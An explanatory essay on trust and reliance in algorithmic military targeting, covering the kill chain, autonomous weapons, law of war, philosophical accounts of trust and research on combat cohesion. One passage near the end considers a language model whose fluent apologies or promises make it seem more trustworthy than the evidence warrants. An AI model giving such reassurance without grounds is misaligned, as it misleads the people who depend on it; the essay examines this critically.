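# Trusting an algorithm and trusting a person, and what changes when the decision is to kill

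## How algorithms take part in military targeting

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, rank the candidates and match a weapon to each. It has always depended on trusting what other people report. A pilot drops a bomb on coordinates from an intelligence officer she may never have met, and the officer took them from a scout's report or a photograph. Software now supplies some of this information by marking buildings and people as possible targets and estimating how many civilians a bomb would kill. In some weapons, it also starts the attack without further human action.

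Soldiers usually trust a colleague because they have been through things together, have seen the colleague's judgement at work and can hold each other to account. Trust in an algorithm, a procedure that turns data into an output, rests almost entirely on its test record, the evidence of how well it performed in trials and in use. How far a test record can replace these other grounds for trust, and whether it can do so when the output leads to a death, depends first on what the algorithm does.

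Computers have been used in this work since at least the late 1950s, when the American air-defence network SAGE combined radar readings into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach them (CNAS, 2021). Traditional systems follow fixed rules, and the same input always yields the same output. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) contrasts them with newer systems that find statistical patterns in large bodies of data, often in ways that people find hard to follow from input to output. Armies want the newer systems because their staff can't review all the data they collect. By 2019, US drones over the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video. Joseph Votel, the general who led US forces in the region from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his people often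 left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts.

### One strike, from sensor to assessment

Militaries call the steps from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm, follows a fictional strike through those steps. Airwars says the technology in the account is already used in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

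An army is watching a town across the border from which its enemy has launched attacks. Satellites, phone networks and hacked street cameras supply far more data than its analysts can examine. Software compares satellite images over time and flags twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. An analyst would once have searched the images by eye, but now starts from this list. One of the sites is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army draws a geofence around it, a virtual boundary that sets off an alert when a phone crosses it.

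Software intercepts and translates a text message, and the words "launching soon" appear on an analyst's screen. The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The system matches the phone's SIM card to a thirty-year-old man called Christo and scores him seven out of ten for the likelihood that he belongs to the enemy force. Seven is the threshold for classing someone as a member. His file lists six calls in two weeks to members of that force, three trips near one of its bases, a handful of social-media posts, and online contacts of whom a fifth to a third are enemy soldiers. A man with a brother in the army might have a similar record. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the score, and confirms it without reading the whole file. If Christo is a civilian, he is now a false positive, meaning a person or object that someone, or some system, has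 wrongly marked as a lawful target.

An earlier US National Security Agency programme, Skynet, reportedly scored people in a similar way. It used phone metadata from Pakistan's mobile network and gave high scores to suspected couriers for terrorist groups. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that such programmes were probably only one part of how the United States identified targets for drone strikes.

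In the story, a surveillance drone then takes off. Its vision software identifies trucks, crates and four figures, and classifies the figures as military-age males based on their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the crates are probably linked to the recent attacks and recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

Airwars wrote the story to show where errors get in, and the missing translator and three-minute clock make them somewhat more likely. Much targeting is slower. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out US doctrine, separates deliberate targeting, where planners schedule attacks on known targets, from dynamic targeting, where staff respond to opportunities as they arise, usually within the current day's operations. The trucks at the community centre call for dynamic targeting. Had the army planned the attack weeks ahead, more people would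 have reviewed the building. Analysts would have judged how much the enemy depended on it and how quickly the enemy could replace it. A board would have validated it by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places. Intelligence agencies can vet a target that the commander thinks is easy to mistake for something else, but this step is optional because vetting every target would overwhelm them.

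The commander, or a delegate, approves a ranked list of the remaining targets. Software can now do part of the ranking and much of the work that follows. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists the jobs that AI tools perform or assist with in the Maven Smart System, the US military's platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes. The tools prioritise courses of action, pair targets with available weapons, estimate harm to civilians and damage to civilian property, and help assess the results.

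For the community centre, software could compare several bombs and predict what each would destroy. The estimate of civilian deaths still depends on a figure for how many people are in and around the building at that hour, and an analyst who has watched the place for a week may know something the drone's camera misses. The commander approves or refuses the strike with a military lawyer's advice, though software may have written the intelligence report they both read. A pilot or drone operator releases the weapon, and software may steer it over the last stretch of its flight. Afterwards, analysts use software to help them work out what the weapon hit and whom it killed.

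### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Nearly all the software in that strike belongs to a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a person who then decides. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort such systems by their output. Some describe what has happened, such as trucks visiting a building. Some make predictions, such as that a man probably belongs to the enemy force. Others prescribe an action, such as attacking now with a particular weapon. Many systems do more than one of these, and a prescription leaves the person much less to work out than a description does.

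An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator can override but that attack if the operator does nothing. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Such weapons do not need recent AI. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s. The Pentagon classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

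Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend as much on its owner's orders as on its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets by themselves and could plausibly count as autonomous weapons. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each attack. An army that dropped that requirement could turn much the same aircraft into an autonomous weapon.

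The line also blurs when a person approves names that software has selected. Suppose a system scans the records of 100,000 phones and displays forty names, and an officer approves thirty-six of them. This counts as decision support because a person approved each target, but the software did nearly all of the selecting. The officer never saw the other 99,960 records, and so could not notice that a hundred shopkeepers had the same pattern of calls as the man at the top of the list. The evidence for each name also came from the system. The officer can veto a name, but with three minutes for each, the veto is a weak check. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that people in this position can become "rubber stamps".

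David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The forty names fit neither description well. The officer's veto is still useful, because the officer can stop, telephone a colleague or wait for the translator, and nobody is in a position to do that once a fully autonomous weapon has been launched. How useful it is depends on how long the officer has and on whether any of the evidence comes from outside the system.

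Armed forces now use decision-support systems on a large scale, but there is less public evidence about autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) said Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, about twice as many as in January. Another official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war with Iran. Those figures come from the system's owner and measure volume, not accuracy. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October. The V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence attributes to Russia, can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. Just Security knows of no report that the United States deploys offensive weapons of this kind, but also of no direct official denial.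 At the end of September the US defence secretary announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an Amnesty International official points to growing reports that autonomous weapons are being tested and deployed. Outsiders often cannot tell how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

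### The law an attack must satisfy

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Anews reports that a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to two more years of work but did not open negotiations on binding rules. In the meantime, the general law of war applies whether a person or a machine picks the target. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take every feasible step to spare civilians, such as checking the target again, choosing a smaller weapon or waiting.

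The distinction between military and civilian targets is largely a matter of fact. For example, if crates at a community centre hold either rockets or flour, software that classifies them is right or wrong. Some cases are hard because civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and people disagree about whether driving a truck counts. But someone with enough access could count most of the errors.

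Proportionality, by contrast, requires a value judgement that facts alone can't settle. Suppose the commander knows all the facts, including that rockets are stored in the centre and that six civilians next door will probably die in the blast. Software can supply the number of civilians, but no measurement can show how many civilian lives the rockets are worth, and the commander must judge that to decide whether the deaths would be "excessive". Precaution involves both facts and values. Software can list the alternatives to an attack, but deciding which are "feasible" means judging how much delay or danger to its own troops an army should accept to protect strangers. A force can settle such questions in advance, for instance by fixing a ceiling on expected civilian deaths for each class of target and letting software apply it. The person who fixed the ceiling then made the value judgement,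 perhaps months earlier and without any particular building in mind.

### Who depends on whom

The operator depends on the system for what appears on the screen, and therefore also on people the operator will never meet, such as those who labelled its training images. Whether this dependence can amount to trust, or only to reliance, is a separate dispute.

Commanders depend heavily on intelligence analysts. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, so most of the choices have already been made by the time a file reaches the person who approves it. The commander is still responsible for the decision. Under the doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, intelligence agencies that vet a target clarify the risk and uncertainty for the commander but do not take on a share of the risk.

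Soldiers depend on their commander, whose choice of targets determines what dangers they face and what they will have done. Civilians near the target depend on all of these people and on the system. They have the most to lose and are the least able to check the decision. Christo, for example, cannot see his score, and nobody will ask him about the phone calls.

An operator can trust a system too much or too little, and either error can kill civilians. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on a wrong output or by missing something the machine failed to flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. An analyst who confirms a target scored seven after reading half the file shows automation bias if the score did not deserve that much trust. An analyst shows algorithm aversion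 by overriding a reliable system's warning that families are sleeping in the building because the warning came from a computer.

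## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Saying that an operator trusts a system too much assumes that people can trust systems. Many philosophers deny this. They hold that people trust one another but only rely on machines, as they rely on a shelf to hold up books.

### What trust adds to reliance

To rely on someone or something is to act on the expectation that they will perform, whatever their motives may be. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust also involves depending on the other's good will. She imagines shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food in their local shop. If they have to keep buying there, they may count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. They are then relying on other people's fear, which is compatible with ill will. Kant's neighbours similarly relied on his regular habits as a clock, so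 if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down.

Baier defines trust, as a first approximation, as accepting vulnerability to another person's ill will, or lack of good will, without expecting it. Such trust can exist between enemies, as when soldiers raise a white flag and trust the other side not to fire. Trusting someone also gives them some discretion, and good will does not excuse exceeding it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant to improve it.

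Later philosophers mostly kept Baier's contrast but disagreed about what the trusting person expects. Richard Holton described trust as reliance from a "participant stance", in which we are ready to praise or blame the one we rely on, or to feel betrayed by them. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* criticizes his account, among others. Karen Jones described trust as a kind of optimism about another's good will and competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her point that this optimism restricts the inferences we draw. If a trusted friend is late, for example, we think of traffic before contempt. Jones later defined a trustworthy person as one who is competent in the relevant domain and would treat the fact that another person is counting on her as a compelling reason to do what they are counting on her for. Donati (2024) quotes this definition in *Trust, trustworthiness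 and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*.

On Russell Hardin's account, as Banu summarises it, we trust people when we think it is in their interest to make our interests part of their own. A supplier who wants next year's contract, for example, has a reason to deliver on time this year. Katherine Hawley focused on people's commitments rather than their motives. One of her examples, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, is a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A co-worker who eats the leftovers is only relying on him. But if the two enjoy eating together and he has told her what he will bring tomorrow, she may reasonably feel betrayed when he brings nothing, because he had more or less committed himself.

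These accounts can differ on whether one person trusts another. Suppose a staff officer double-checks a pilot's coordinates only because an error would keep him from being promoted. Hardin could say the pilot trusts him, provided she thinks his own interest includes hers. For Hawley, she can trust him to do the check because his post commits him to it, whatever his reasons for doing it. On Baier's account, she merely relies on him unless she also expects some good will.

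### Performance trust and moral trust

Psychologists use the word "trust" less strictly, and have mostly asked what makes people willing to depend on someone. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust within organisations, trust depends on the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, uses a two-part model from management research: competence and integrity. She cites research suggesting that a single failure of integrity can end trust in a way that a single incompetent act does not. A scout who misreads a map will probably get another chance, but one who reports a patrol he never made may not.

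In 2004 Lee and See adapted this kind of model to automation, proposing that people judge a machine by its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose comes closest to benevolence, but it belongs to the designers. Lee and See define trust as an attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. A sailor's attitude to a compass would satisfy this definition. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, complains that research built on the definition does not clearly separate trust from "strategic reliance", which means depending on another for purely practical reasons, without thinking that the other should take that dependence into account.

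Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how ordinary people use words connected with trust and found that the words fell into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. They call the first two performance trust and the last two moral trust. People tend to want machines to be reliable and capable, and want one another to be sincere and ethical as well. Heather Roff and David Danks make a roughly similar distinction for weapons, between expecting predictable behaviour and understanding another's values.

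Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, applies Malle and Ullman's scheme to targeting. One system might reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without taking nearby civilians into account. Another might strike less often because its designers built in safeguards against killing bystanders. Wood thinks it is a mistake to rank the two on a single scale of trustworthiness. Trust depends largely on the mission, since peacekeepers may find a highly lethal drone deeply untrustworthy while a regular unit fighting another army trusts it for the same lethality.

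Wood's example is a good reason to look beyond hit rates, but a weaker reason to think that machines can earn moral trust. Testers can count how often a system holds back when civilians are present, just as they count how often it hits a truck, so restraint is also a matter of performance, measured against a better specification. Sincerity is harder to reduce to performance, but in this example Wood means the sincerity of the people who deploy the system.

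### The argument for reliance only

The argument that people can only rely on machines goes roughly like this. Anyone who trusts is open to betrayal, whereas failed reliance brings only disappointment. To betray a person, something must be able to recognise that the person depends on it and respond to that fact. Algorithms cannot do this, so nobody can trust them.

Hawley illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with a glass vase. If a friend promises to look after it and carelessly breaks it, its owner may be angry and demand an apology. If a shelf collapses under it, she may be upset, but it would be absurd to demand an apology from the shelf. According to Donati, the prevailing view among philosophers who write about AI is that machines, like the shelf, can be relied on but not trusted. One of them, Fabio Fossa, argues that artificial agents have no aims except those their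 designers gave them, and so cannot choose between competing aims in the way that betrayal requires. Mark Ryan would rename "trustworthy AI" as "reliable AI" or drop the phrase. Philosophers who hold this view also worry that people who speak of trusting software will start to hold the software responsible for what its owners did.

Betrayal may be too dramatic a test. Baier wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most of the later literature for ignoring the difference. A navigator who forgets to pass on a weather report has let the crew down, but few people would call it treachery. This correction does not harm the argument, because a shelf cannot let anyone down in this sense either. O'Neil (2017), in *Betraying Trust*, points out a more damaging ambiguity. Philosophers who say that trust is open to betrayal usually mean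 that trusting people are disposed to feel betrayed. That is a claim about their psychology, whereas the argument about machines depends on whether anyone has in fact betrayed them.

People do feel betrayed by things. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, collects examples from climbers whose ropes have gone bad and from earthquake survivors, one of whom called betrayal by the ground "the ultimate treachery". He concludes that one form of trust has nothing to do with another's motives. To trust something in this sense is to not question that it will do its job. We are disposed to accept that it will, and also to turn away doubts about accepting it. When something we have built into our own thinking or movement in this way fails, we react as we do to a failing memory or a shaking hand. Nguyen thinks this is why a collapsing bookshelf merely annoys us, while a car whose steering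 suddenly fails feels like a betrayal.

Nguyen does not claim that ropes deserve moral criticism, and he says he is describing one form of trust among others. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, also extends trust to objects and surroundings, as a basic stance that comes before any justified belief. If they are right, not all trust can be betrayed by the thing trusted. The argument then holds only for trust as Baier, Jones and Hawley understand it, where one expects the other to care or to keep a commitment. It helps to reserve the word "trust" for that and to call Nguyen's attitude unquestioning reliance.

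Some analysts rely on targeting software without questioning it. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who knows how fallible memory is but still acts without hesitation on her own memory of when her doctor's appointment is. An analyst might likewise say in a survey that the software makes mistakes and then accept every name it displays. Another analyst, with three minutes for each name, may doubt all of them and confirm them anyway, as Baier's shoppers go on buying food. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* notes that reliance responds to practical reasons in a way that trust does not. An order or a deadline can make an officer rely on a system without making him trust it, so the number of people who use a system is poor evidence of what they think of it.

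The claim that betrayal requires an ability to recognise dependence is easier to defend. Baier allows that people can trust someone who doesn't know they do, but that person could at least have found out. In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman describes someone who does what another person trusted her to do, but only because somebody coerced her. Hinchman thinks she has betrayed the trust even though she hasn't disappointed the other person's expectation. The betrayal seems to lie in how she treats the other person's dependence on her. Treating that dependence well need not involve warm feelings. Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor simply for her professionalism, without expecting good will.

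Whether an algorithm can recognise that someone depends on it varies with the algorithm. The scoring system in Airwars's fictional strike gives Christo seven out of ten whether the analyst has three minutes or a week, and whether or not anybody will check the result. Nothing in the account suggests that the analyst's dependence enters the calculation. Systems like this cannot recognise dependence, and the same is probably true of most software that ranks targets.

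Nickel thinks more complex systems invite something closer to trust. They perceive and respond to their surroundings, and we judge their representations and inferences to be correct or incorrect, as we judge a speaker's. He adds that there are engineers behind them and that designers often give them human features. He discusses a review of more than a hundred studies that includes advice on the politeness, eye movements and even chin shape of computer agents. Nickel calls such cues shallow on their own because designers add them and they don't reflect an underlying person. His point about correctness is stronger, though perhaps not strong enough, since a printed map can also be correct or incorrect, yet it cannot betray a hiker. Nickel concedes that this notion of trust may be thinner than trust between people.

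Donati thinks it is wrong to treat autonomous systems as moral agents, but equally wrong to treat them as mere objects, because a drone that decides whether to attack has a moral impact that a bookshelf lacks. But a badly built bridge can also kill dozens of people, and that does not turn a driver's reliance on it into trust. Donati anticipates a version of this objection about landmines, and replies that an autonomous weapon assesses the situation before it attacks, while a landmine does not. This difference is real, and it gives people more to examine in a weapon than in a bridge, but it does not show that the weapon can respond to anyone's dependence on it.

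### A rope, a dog, an agency and a language model

The simplest case is a climbing rope, which has no will, interests or commitments, so for Baier, Jones, Hardin and Hawley a climber can only rely on it. For Nguyen, an experienced climber trusts the rope completely, because she no longer gives any attention to worrying about it. Beginners often know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use but are still afraid. In one training method, they jump off just above their last anchor repeatedly until they are bored. They had good evidence from the start that the rope would hold, and through the falls they develop a settled attitude of trust.

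A guide dog shows further differences between the accounts. Many owners would say their dog cares about them, which is close to what Baier requires. The dog responds to its owner's movements and may refuse to step off the kerb when a car is coming. Jones's later definition requires more, because a trustworthy party must recognise that someone is counting on her and roughly what for, and it is unclear how much of this a dog understands. Hawley's account rules the dog out because a dog cannot make commitments. If the dog chases a squirrel into the road, its owner may well feel let down, but it would be odd to ask the dog for an explanation.

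Wood proposes animals as a starting point for thinking about opaque military systems, with the soldier as a "handler" who remains responsible for what the system does. The analogy fits in that a soldier and a system, like a handler and a dog, need long training together, and the soldier must learn what throws the system off. Devitt, writing about a rescue dog, adds the ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions, such as its first avalanche. The analogy fits less well on Baier's terms, because a handler can reasonably believe that her dog is attached to her, while a soldier has no comparable grounds for believing this of a target-recognition program.

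A public agency poses the opposite difficulty, because it can make commitments but has no feelings of its own. Jones, in her earlier work, deliberately stretched the idea of having a will to include firms and government bodies. Hawley's account fits easily, since a food-safety agency that certifies a product as free of nuts is making a public commitment. The agency can also respond to dependence, because a parent can write to it and an official can reopen the file. If an inspector missed a contaminated batch, the agency let the parent down, but if the agency knew and hid the fact, "betrayed" seems the right word. Nguyen would be less sure. He says that a distant bureaucrat who mishandles a visa may make us furious but does not betray us, because we never worked closely enough together. Betrayal may be, as he puts it, an intimate notion, but people who discover an official cover-up do use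 the word, and Hawley's account explains why better than his does.

The example of the agency shows that what we trust doesn't have to be a single mind. This slightly strengthens the case for trusting complex software, but the agency is made up of people who can understand a complaint and have to answer it.

A language model that explains itself and apologises is the hardest of the four cases. Devitt suggests that fully fledged trust seems to involve something like the ability to apologise when we let people down, and a model can word an apology better than most officers can. Suppose an officer tells the model that he will act on its answer without checking, and it then adds a warning and recommends a second source. The model's output has changed because the officer said he would depend on it. On a purely functional reading of Jones's definition, that looks like the beginning of trustworthiness,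 and Jones did say that "only agents, natural or artificial" can be objects of trust. On a stricter reading, the model must also treat the officer's dependence as a reason, and the changed output does not show whether it does. One could at least test whether the model remains cautious when the officer phrases the request differently, or when he is plainly depending on the answer but has not said so.

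The accounts also differ over the promise. If the model prints that it will check every name against the no-strike list, Hawley would ask whether those words commit it to anything. A person who makes such a promise can remember it and be held to it next week. Whether a model can depends on how its makers have connected it to records of earlier conversations, and on whether a broken promise has any consequence for it. Baier would ask whether the model has good will, and fluent regret is weak evidence of that. Hardin would ask about its interests, and the clearest interests involved are those of the company that sells it. An apology may persuade the officer that the fault is gone when nobody has repaired anything. Nickel uses the term "deceptive manipulation" for designs that make a system seem more trustworthy without giving better grounds for trust.

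### What to look for, and what to demand after a failure

People deciding whether to rely on something look for evidence that it performs the task in the conditions at hand. To trust someone, they also need evidence of what that person cares about and whether they keep commitments when doing so requires sacrifice. This additional evidence applies to a wider range of situations. Devitt reports that people carry judgements of integrity across different parts of a relationship, while judgements of competence stay closer to one domain. An officer who once owned up to a mistake in the supply accounts has given colleagues some reason to believe her about a target. But a program's success at recognising tanks in a desert is very little evidence of how it will classify people in a market.

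Checking on people can also damage trust, while checking software takes only time and staff. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who trusts a driver to go straight home but then secretly follows the car all the way, by which point the trust seems to have gone. Colleagues who discover that an officer rechecks everything they do may take offence or stop telling him things. Trust can improve the person who receives it, as parents hope when they give a teenager an important job. An army's reliance on a classifier does not make the classifier more accurate unless somebody uses the results to correct it.

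A good record can be misleading for both people and programs. Hinchman's coerced performer would have a perfect record, and a program can give correct answers for reasons that will fail elsewhere. Nickel's two conditions for warranted trust in automation partly address this problem. First, users need grounds for expecting the system to perform competently, which can come from their own experience, the judgement of peers or the designers' commitment to take users' interests into account. Second, if users knew what influenced the system, they would on reflection accept those influences as relevant and suitably weighted. Nickel's example is a recruiter who believes that fairness requires affirmative action but whose software ignores sex and age in the name of fairness. The analyst in Airwars's story might similarly reject Christo's score on learning that it came mostly from telephone calls to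 a brother.

Nickel states his second condition in terms of the user's own interests. This works reasonably well for a recruiter but badly for a targeting officer, who might care mainly about speed and so endorse everything that influenced a fast and careless system. For targeting, the condition would have to require that the influences be acceptable given what the officer owes to people near the target, which is much more than a tool needs to satisfy its user.

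After a rope fails, someone who only relied on it can inspect it, throw it away or test others from the same batch. After software fails, they can also demand records of what it displayed, a correction, and new trials before anyone uses it again. Someone who trusted a person can demand an explanation, an apology, and some sign that the person will act differently. Someone let down by software has to make those demands of the people who built it, approved it or told others to depend on it. An operator's anger at the program may be understandable, and on Nguyen's account it has some justification, because it responds to the failure of something the operator had stopped questioning.

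None of these accounts of trust covers the people a strike hits. For Baier, a person who trusts accepts being vulnerable, which Christo never did. If he was a civilian and the strike killed him, his family can demand an explanation because the army wronged him, whether or not anyone trusted the software.

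## How people come to trust one another in combat

Soldiers come to trust one another by seeing how each behaves under pressure, learning how each thinks, and living in a group whose members have to answer to one another. These three usually develop together over months of training and fighting, but one can exist without the others. A soldier may know that a new lieutenant reasons well, for example, but not whether she will freeze under fire.

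### Experience, judgement and a shared relationship

Soldiers learn things about each other under fire that they could not learn in barracks, such as whether a comrade keeps watching his own sector when shells land and whether his radio reports stay accurate when he is frightened. They often must rely on this knowledge because they cannot check anything for themselves. The Bradley, an American armoured vehicle, carries infantrymen in a rear compartment. One Bradley commander interviewed for *Why They Fight* (Wong, Kolditz and colleagues, 2003) said that the men in the back might as well be in a dark room, and that their trust in him and his gunner helped keep him going.

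People show their judgement in the reasons they give and the orders they question. Suppose a lieutenant tells her sergeant to search a house after dark, and he asks whether anyone knows who lives there. She learns more about his judgement from that question than from many orders he carried out in silence, because he could have obeyed those without thinking. She also learns what he was thinking about, and can correct any bad reasoning before someone gets hurt.

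During the fight for Baghdad in 2003, the psychologist Patrick Sweeney surveyed American officers and enlisted soldiers about what made them trust their leaders. He found three main factors: competence, character and caring (Wake Forest University, *Patrick Sweeney research featured in ‘The 3 C’s of Trust’*). His ranking of ten attributes puts competence first, loyalty second, honesty third and courage, including the moral courage to stand up to authority, seventh (Thayer Leadership, *The Importance of Moral Courage*). In *Trust and Influence in Combat* (2009), Sweeney, Thompson and Blanton then tested a model in which leaders earn trust by getting people to depend on one another cooperatively and by showing competence and good character. The model was plausible both in combat and in a non-combat replication, although a good statistical fit does not prove that these things cause trust.

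Competence may rank so high partly because soldiers take it as a sign of caring. An officer who learns to call in artillery accurately, for example, does more for her platoon than one who remembers birthdays. Harold Winton, an officer and scholar quoted in an NDU Press book on officership, thinks that in war professional skill is a much better sign of concern for subordinates than humility or approachability.

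Soldiers who depend on one another also share the same risks. A sentry who falls asleep endangers himself as well as his friends, so they have reason to expect him to stay awake even if they doubt his affection for them. The sociologist Charles Moskos, who interviewed soldiers in Vietnam, suggested that their bonds might come from concern for their own safety rather than from altruism. Soldiers in Iraq described warmer bonds to Wong and colleagues. One said that if a comrade died through his fault, "it would be worse than death to me". Several said they had grown close mostly because they had spent weeks sitting shoulder to shoulder in the dirt with nothing to do but talk.

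The experience of journalists who travelled with the troops shows that sharing a risk can build trust by itself. One of them, who had no military skill to show the soldiers, thought they were suspicious of him at first but came to trust him as he faced the same threats and put up with the same hardships without complaint. They had seen how he behaved when things were bad, and he would still be there the next morning if he let them down.

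### How a few acts support a prediction

Suppose a private has seen her corporal admit that he lost a radio when nobody had noticed it was missing, and go back under fire for a wounded man from another platoon. She now expects him to tell the truth about a patrol that got lost, and not to leave her behind in a flooded river, though she has never seen him in either situation. She has inferred his values from what he did, and used them to predict what he would do in each case.

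A soldier who sees a corporal go back under fire for a wounded man can trust him on so little evidence because she assumes that his mind is much like her own. She knows what it is like to be shot at, so she knows how hard it was for him to go back. Dangerous acts are stronger evidence than easy ones because people who don't care about others rarely perform them. Suppose half the soldiers in a company would reliably take serious risks for others. If nine in ten of these would have gone back for the wounded man, and only one in ten of the rest, then seeing the corporal do it raises the chance that he is reliable from 50 to 90 per cent. Seeing him carry a tired man's pack would be much weaker evidence. If 95 per cent of the reliable soldiers and 80 per cent of the others would do that, the chance rises only to 54 per cent.

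Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish "thin" trust, which rests on predictable behaviour, from "thick" trust, which rests on understanding another's values. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck. They need thick trust in one another because training cannot cover every situation they will meet. Thick trust also helps explain why they accept comrades with modest test records. A Booz Allen Hamilton scientist writing for C4ISRNET points out that the army counts a soldier as a useful marksman if he hits little more than half his targets, whereas people would probably expect an armed machine never to miss.

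Roff and Danks think autonomous weapons fall awkwardly between equipment and comrades. They can behave in new ways, which weakens thin trust, and they need not have anything like human reasons, which blocks thick trust. So soldiers may trust a weapon less as it becomes more autonomous, at least in the near future. Roff and Danks suggest, among other remedies, bringing the weapon to boot camp or on low-stakes missions with the whole unit. This would give soldiers more experience of how the weapon behaves, but it's less clear that it would help them understand why it behaves that way.

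Predicting what someone will do from their character often fails between people too. A man who is brave under fire may be a coward in front of his colonel, because facing physical danger and facing a superior's anger take different kinds of courage. The corporal may have gone back for the wounded man because his lieutenant was watching. Good character also doesn't make up for a lack of skill, and an honest soldier who can't read a thermal image will misreport what it shows. Assuming that other people think as we do is riskiest with strangers from another society. A soldier who would run from a patrol only if he had something to hide may suspect a villager who is running because the last patrol arrested his brother.

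### Friendship, the task and strangers

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a unit performs well because its members like one another or because they are committed to the same job. *Unit Cohesion and the Military Mission* defines social cohesion as the emotional bonds of friendship, liking, caring and closeness in a group. Task cohesion is a shared commitment to a goal that requires the whole group's effort. The dispute had political consequences because the Pentagon at the time defended its restrictions on gay soldiers by saying they would damage cohesion.

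*Why They Fight* makes the best-known recent case that friendship motivates soldiers to fight. In the spring of 2003, while the fighting continued, Wong and colleagues interviewed more than forty American soldiers and more than thirty Iraqi prisoners. They asked both groups what had made them want to keep going, a question the sociologist Samuel Stouffer had put to American soldiers in the Second World War. The Americans most often answered that they fought for their buddies. Nearly all the Iraqis said they fought out of fear of what the ruling Baath Party would do to them if they stopped. The Iraqis' squads had little or no cohesion, and the men surrendered with little concern about letting one another down.

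These interviews are good evidence of what soldiers say motivates them, but they did not measure how well anybody fought. The contrast with the Iraqis is also hard to interpret. One Iraqi platoon had only nine of its more than 48 men, and one captured officer had no map, no plan and no contact with his headquarters. An army in that condition might well have collapsed even if its soldiers had been close friends.

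The evidence suggests that task cohesion matters more to performance than social cohesion does. Robert MacCoun concluded in a 1993 RAND report that task cohesion goes with better performance, while social cohesion has little relation to it and can even impair it. He and two colleagues later made the same argument against *Why They Fight*. According to a 2006 press release from the Palm Center, evidence from military desegregation, police forces and fire departments supports them. The centre campaigned on this question, and its director was one of MacCoun's co-authors, but other work supports the same conclusion. Woodruff (2010) describes soldiers who were comfortable in combat beside men they disliked, because they had confidence in those men's abilities and commitment. He adds that racially integrated units in Vietnam performed quite well although friendships between black and white soldiers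 were uncommon.

A field study of Antarctic research stations, *The Relationship between Cohesiveness and Effectiveness in Small Isolated Groups*, suggests how both sides could be partly right. How much station members liked one another was mostly unrelated to how well they and their supervisors thought the group performed, but groups whose members liked one another had fewer emotional symptoms. Groups whose members actively disliked one another did receive poorer ratings. If soldiers are similar, friendship may help them endure a war but do little to improve how well they fight.

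*The Misconceived Construct of Task Cohesion* argues that working together on a task is part of performance and so should not be counted as a cause of it. If so, some of the correlation between task cohesion and performance comes from measuring the same thing twice, and that is a reason to discount the results. Still, Woodruff's soldiers show that people can trust one another in combat without liking one another, if they believe in one another's skill and commitment.

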